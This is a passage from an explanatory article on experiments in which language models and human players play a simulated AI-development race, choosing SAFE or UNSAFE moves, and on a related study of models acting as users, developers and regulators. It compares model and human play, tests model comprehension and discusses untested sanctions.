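| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played safe more often as the risk rose, but the change was much more gradual than the theory predicts. GPT-5-nano played safe nearly all the time, even where the risk was too low to make safety worthwhile. On average, GPT-5.4-nano played safe about as often as people did, but people responded mainly to their rival's last move, whereas no single factor explained much of the model's play.

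Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching suddenly from unsafe to safe play as the risk rose. It played UNSAFE almost all the time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its rate of UNSAFE play averaged 33 percent over the first five rounds, which implies that it also played safe at 60 percent risk, where the evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play.

This pattern gives a pair the highest payoff. At 10 percent risk, two always-unsafe players expect 61.2 each and two safe players expect 59 each. At 60 percent, the unsafe pair's payoff falls to 27.2 each, while the safe pair's stays at 59. Opus 5 therefore avoided the dilemma, but it was playing a copy of itself, which would tend to make the same choice in the same situation. The result doesn't show how it would treat a less cautious rival.

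People also differed from each other far more than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players' races into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simulation with many copies of one language model may therefore miss much of the variety among people, even if its average is right.

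A single sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive could outweigh every other influence on how the models played. The sentence placed the executive on a six-level scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in five of the seven models and two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Among people, the attitude to risk measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played. The description works as an instruction, so researchers who assign such personalities to simulated companies largely decide in advance how safe those companies will be.

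### Did the language models understand the race?

A language model can give a valid answer without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was correct only 37 percent of the time when working out the state of the race from its history, 22 percent when updating that state, and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs.

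Qwen's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. They used eight stories with the same payoffs and replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. When the race was about technology, Qwen never made the unsafe choice at any risk level. With other stories, it made the unsafe choice in up to a third of its moves.

Changing the story affected Qwen's choices when P stood for SAFE, but not when Q did. Qwen failed a test of whether it understood the game in this form, so these choices provide little evidence about strategy.

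The larger models may follow the game much better, but the researchers did not give them the same test. Without that test, it is unclear whether their unsafe play reflects reasoning about the race, a habit of choosing the safer-sounding word, or mistakes in arithmetic.

### Races with three to five language models

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI nano models. In theory, safety should become harder to sustain with each extra player. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the corresponding rates were 84, 87 and 84 percent.

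SAFE also earned less per round in larger groups, because the market did not grow with the group. Three safe players earned 0.33 each, while five made a loss. GPT-5-nano still mostly played SAFE. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, these results can't separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of lower payoffs.

GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race, while GPT-5.4-nano's varied little. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, it played UNSAFE 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the riskiest players were in the lead because they had played UNSAFE, as may also have happened among people.

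### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, two older models, play all three roles in the regulation game of Alalawi and colleagues. They varied the reward a regulator receives for catching an unsafe developer.

The evolutionary version of this game predicts that users who can see regulators' records, and trust only effective ones, will bring about safe development as long as regulation costs little. In single-round games, GPT-4o matched this prediction, but it also produced safe development when regulation cost ten times as much, where the theory predicts failure. With Mistral Large, by contrast, when trust depended on regulators' records, users mostly refused to adopt, developers were unsafe and regulators were ineffective, even when regulation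 cost little.

Over ten rounds without conditional trust, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then became less cooperative. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and later recovered. Giving one of the three players a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, led to distrust and unsafe development in most of the single-round games where users could see regulators' records. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes to regulation learned from training data.

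The study tests one incentive. When GPT-4o agents playing users could not see regulators' records, the agents playing regulators tended to be more effective if the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher. But the reward went to regulators rather than developers, and the developers were not in a race.

### Sanctions and rewards remain untested on people

In the human experiment, nobody could slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, and no regulator imposed fines. The language-model version had no sanctions or rewards either. These studies therefore don't show whether such incentives would make people in an AI race behave more safely.

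The null result on risk gives some reason to doubt that people will react to a change in payoffs as sharply as the virtual players do. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent lowers an always-unsafe player's expected payoff by about 20 against an unsafe rival and 36 against a safe one. At 60 percent, a penalty of about 6 over the whole race would be enough to make safety prevail if AS and AU were the only strategies. (These are new calculations from the experiment's payoffs.) People in the experiment faced the equivalent of a much larger penalty and did not become measurably safer. They might respond differently to a fine, which is certain and immediate, or to a rival's disapproval.

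The experiment came out of *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a Teesside University project that began in 2023 and that the university still lists as active. The plan was to pay people to play an AI race with some form of regulation. A search in October 2026 found no experiment that tested sanctions or rewards on people in this race. Fernández Domingos and Han leave such measures to future work and suggest trying monitoring, liability, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

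The present design cannot test the theory's most unusual claim, that a sanction can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. In the theory, such a sanction works by delaying or preventing the unsafe developer's victory. But the experimental race stops after a random number of rounds, however far the players have got. If both lost the same speed, the unsafe player would still be ahead when the race stopped and would collect the same prize at the same time. To test the claim, players would have to race to a fixed finish line and lose something by reaching it late.
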